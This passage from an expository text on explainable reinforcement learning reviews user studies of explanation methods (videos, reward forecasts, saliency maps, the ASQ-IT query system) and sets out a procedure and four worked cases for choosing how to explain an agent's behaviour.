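Since agents learn to maximise reward over time, Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. One hundred people each saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind. Random guessing would give 25% correct answers. People also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind had helped them understand the agent's goal.

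| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and graph of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos were reliably better than guessing. Most of the reward forecasts' advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which was the only agent with negative rewards. People identified it correctly about half the time, but they were right only about 30% of the time for the other three goals combined. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

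People thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they gave little more than half as many correct answers with it. Of the 48 answers that people marked "very confident" after reading such a sentence, only 20.8% were correct. The reward forecasts came second for accuracy but last in the ratings. An owner who chose by ratings would have preferred the sentence to the forecasts, even though people who read it did barely better than guessing.

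Two other studies also found that satisfaction ratings were a poor guide to which explanation helped people more. In the study by Septon and colleagues, reward charts led to more correct answers, but people with charts were no more satisfied or confident than people with highlight clips. In the study of policy updates by Solomon and colleagues, satisfaction ratings did not indicate which display helped people spot a harmful update. Satisfaction still matters because people may stop using an explanation they dislike.

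The test by Towers and colleagues also has limits. The instructions confused some participants, and there were only four questions per explanation. Mark Towers also developed the two methods that performed best, and the question about long-term goals suits them better than the two methods that explain only the next action.

This study used the saliency method of Puri and colleagues, whose maps helped chess players solve more puzzles. In chess, the players had to find a good move, and a map of the important pieces narrowed the search. In Ms. Pac-Man, people had to infer the agent's goal, and a bright patch around a ghost could mean that the agent was hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to get caught. Since both studies used the same method, its usefulness must depend on the task and perhaps on the reader's knowledge. This contrast is some of the best evidence for starting with the person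 and the question when choosing a method.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps begin with the reader because later steps only make sense once the owner knows what the explanation has to achieve.

1. Describe who is asking. A job title is a start, but the description should also say what the person knows about the task and about machine learning, and what decision depends on the answer.

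2. Write down the question in the person's own words and match it to one of the six. Bekkemoen's mapping of questions to methods then narrows the choice. For a "why" question, the owner should also find out whether the person wants conditions or consequences.

3. Find out whether the owner can retrain the agent. If so, and if the task has few and meaningful features, a small readable policy comes closest to a general default. If the person needs to know about consequences, the owner can build in separate forecasts of rewards or outcomes.

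4. List what the analyst can use: the inside of the network, its Q-values, its actions in invented situations, a simulator, or only a log. A request to the agent's supplier may widen the choice more cheaply than a cleverer method.

5. Find out how much time the reader has. Someone with a few seconds can use a short announcement, and someone with a few minutes can read a chart or a rule with a handful of conditions. A person who has hours can put questions to an interactive system.

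6. Find out how often the agent and its surroundings change. If the agent changes every day, explanations should come from the running policy or from fresh queries to it. An explanation that takes an analyst a week to prepare suits an agent that stays the same for months.

7. Decide how to test the explanation before building it. The test should include cases in which the agent is wrong, and should measure whether people make better predictions or decisions. A check of fidelity or faithfulness comes first, since there is no point in testing how well people understand a false explanation.

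An agent may need less retraining than its owner expects. Towers retrained Atari agents to forecast each future reward, and they came close to ordinary performance within four million frames of play, a tenth of the frames the original agents had needed. He suggests that such an agent could replace the original or explain it. Replacement is safer for anyone who needs faithful explanations, because an agent that only explains another is a surrogate and may not reflect how the original makes decisions.

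The answers can also conflict. A worker may have only two seconds but want to know why the robot is coming closer, which a safe announcement can't fully explain. In that case, the owner should provide one explanation for the moment and a separate one for later.

### Four cases

A developer finds that a new version of the delivery robot sometimes turns back in an empty corridor. The developer can retrain the robot, inspect every part of it and spend hours on the problem, but the robot changes daily. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) lists three goals developers have for explanations: to identify abnormal behaviour, to find an agent's limits and to build appropriate trust among its users. The first goal is the pressing one here, and the developer needs to know why the robot turns back.

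The best choice is to give the robot a separate Q-function for each type of reward and keep this structure throughout development. Charts of the Q-functions' values then stay current despite the daily changes, and they show whether the robot turns back because of delay, damage or some reward that nobody expected to matter. Such charts exposed the agent's unfounded predictions of penalties in the study by Anderson and colleagues. If a chart shows an unreasonably high prediction of damage, the developer can alter parts of the input to find out which ones cause it. To test the approach, a colleague could plant a known fault in a copy of the robot and see whether the developer finds it sooner with the charts than without them.

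A clinician may use an agent that recommends a lower dose of a drug than the clinician would normally give, and that the supplier does not allow the hospital to retrain. The clinician has only a few minutes, and knows a lot about the illness but little about reinforcement learning. Suresh and colleagues note that physicians have to compare a system's output with their own clinical expectations and justify their recommendations to patients. The clinician therefore needs an answer to a contrastive question, which is why the agent recommended this dose instead of the usual one.

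A forecast of clinical outcomes under both doses fits this question best. It might give a 5% chance of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours on the recommended dose and a 20% chance on the usual one. The clinician can weigh those risks against facts the agent lacks, such as the patient's wishes. If there are few measurements and the supplier can offer a readable policy that performs as well, the hospital should prefer that policy but still ask for the forecasts.

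The forecast for the usual dose needs the most scrutiny, because Ruggeri and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong for actions the agent rejects. If doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients, a program that uses hospital records may also wrongly attribute harm from the illness to the dose. The display should therefore show how uncertain each forecast is, and give no figure if too few similar patients received that dose.

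A test of the explanations should show clinicians recommendations for past cases, including some deliberately bad ones, and count how often they accept the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. The results would not carry over to patients, who may need the same comparison in plainer language, with more about side effects.

Someone who works beside a robot needs to know what it will do next. The worker has only a second or two and may be carrying something, so a chart of Q-values is no use. The robot should announce its next movement, for instance by projecting its path onto the floor or saying "turning left". The announcement program should query the current policy each time. If it can't predict the movement reliably, it should show a general warning instead of a guess, since a confident but wrong announcement could be dangerous.

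An announcement doesn't teach the worker what the robot can and can't do, so a short video before the first shift would help. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes summaries that help people compare robots by showing where their behaviour differs. Earlier summary methods rely on a limited list of separate actions, which a robot with continuous steering doesn't have, so its method measures the divergence between behaviours instead. The employer can test both aids by stopping the robot at random moments in a safe area and asking workers where it is about to go. The employer should repeat the test after every update that changes how the robot moves.

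An auditor may have weeks to investigate why the robot hit the barrier last month, so accuracy matters far more than speed. The auditor needs the version of the policy that was running, the recorded state, the robot's memory if it has one, and any values it computed at the time.

The best choice is to run the saved policy on the recorded state and then change that state one feature at a time. The auditor should first check that the saved policy reproduces the recorded action. If it does not, the version or the record is probably wrong, or the policy chooses partly at random. If the policy is partly random, the auditor can check how likely the recorded action was. A search like the one by Elashkin and Grumberg can then find the smallest change that would have led to a different action. If the robot received a barrier reading of "up" but would have stopped had it received "down", the auditor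 should investigate the sensor next.

This choice gives the auditor results that someone else can repeat. Atrey and colleagues found that the explanations people draw from saliency maps are often impossible to disprove, so the maps would be poor evidence in a dispute. If nobody saved the policy, the auditor can still describe what the log contains but should say that the reason for the action is unknown.

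### When people do not know what to ask

The procedure requires people to state a question, and often they can't. A developer may sense that something is wrong without knowing in which situations it happens. A dispatcher may ask why the robot took the long route and realise from the answer that the real problem is the battery. If an owner settles on one question too early, the explanation may be correct and clear but fail to address the actual problem.

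Interactive explanations are one reply to this objection, because people can improve a question after seeing the answer. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that finds video clips of an agent to match a user's query. At first, they let people write queries freely, but many, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague for a program. The finished system has menus for choosing a start, an end and a condition for what happens in between. Even with a few short menus, the version for a highway task allows 30,000 queries.

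The program translates each query into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour for clips that satisfy it. If a condition has to hold throughout, the formula is

$$(\varphi_s\wedge\varphi_c)\wedge X(\varphi_c\,U\,\varphi_e).$$

Here $\varphi_s$ describes the start, $\varphi_e$ the end and $\varphi_c$ the condition. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $X$ means "from the next step", and $U$ means "until". For the delivery robot, the start could be "at the junction with the barrier down", the condition "carrying a parcel" and the end "at the depot". The program would return clips in which the robot starts at the lowered barrier with a parcel and keeps it until it reaches the depot. The dispatcher could then change the start to "barrier up" and compare the results.

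Forty people recruited online were tested on matching queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Most mistakes came from ignoring the condition in the middle or from confusing "behind" with "in front of". People without training in logic could therefore use the system, though some found it hard at first and wanted fewer options.

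A second study tested whether the queries help with debugging. Amitai and colleagues gave 13 graduate students a driving agent with a hidden fault. The agent began trying to crash whenever it was in a certain lane and directly above another car on the screen. All the students watched the same two example videos and proposed a trigger for the fault. Eight then checked their proposals with the query system, and five checked theirs by watching HIGHLIGHTS clips.

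Six of the eight students with queries revised their proposal, and four of them got closer to the right answer. Only one of the five with highlights revised hers, and her answer got worse. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with highlights. But the groups were tiny, and the one with queries had more room to improve. The scoring may also explain part of the fall, since students could name several triggers at first but only one at the end. The difference in how the students worked is more convincing than the scores. Those with queries could look for cases that would prove them wrong, while those with highlights had to wait for a relevant clip to appear.

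Another option is to combine methods. A short summary can help people see what is worth asking about, and a query or chart can then answer the question. The summary should come first and the details only on request. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, people who received everything at once sometimes did worse than people who received nothing, so the researchers suggest giving explanations on demand. For the dispatcher, this could mean a few clips of the morning's detours, each with a button that compares the expected outcomes of the two routes.

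Neither reply fully solves the problem. A system like ASQ-IT can retrieve only recorded behaviour, and people can ask only about conditions that an expert put in the menus. If the robot takes the long route whenever the floor is wet, but the menus have no option for floor conditions, a dispatcher could try every available query without learning the reason. The owner can reduce this risk by letting people report what they wanted to ask but couldn't, and by adding those conditions to the next version.
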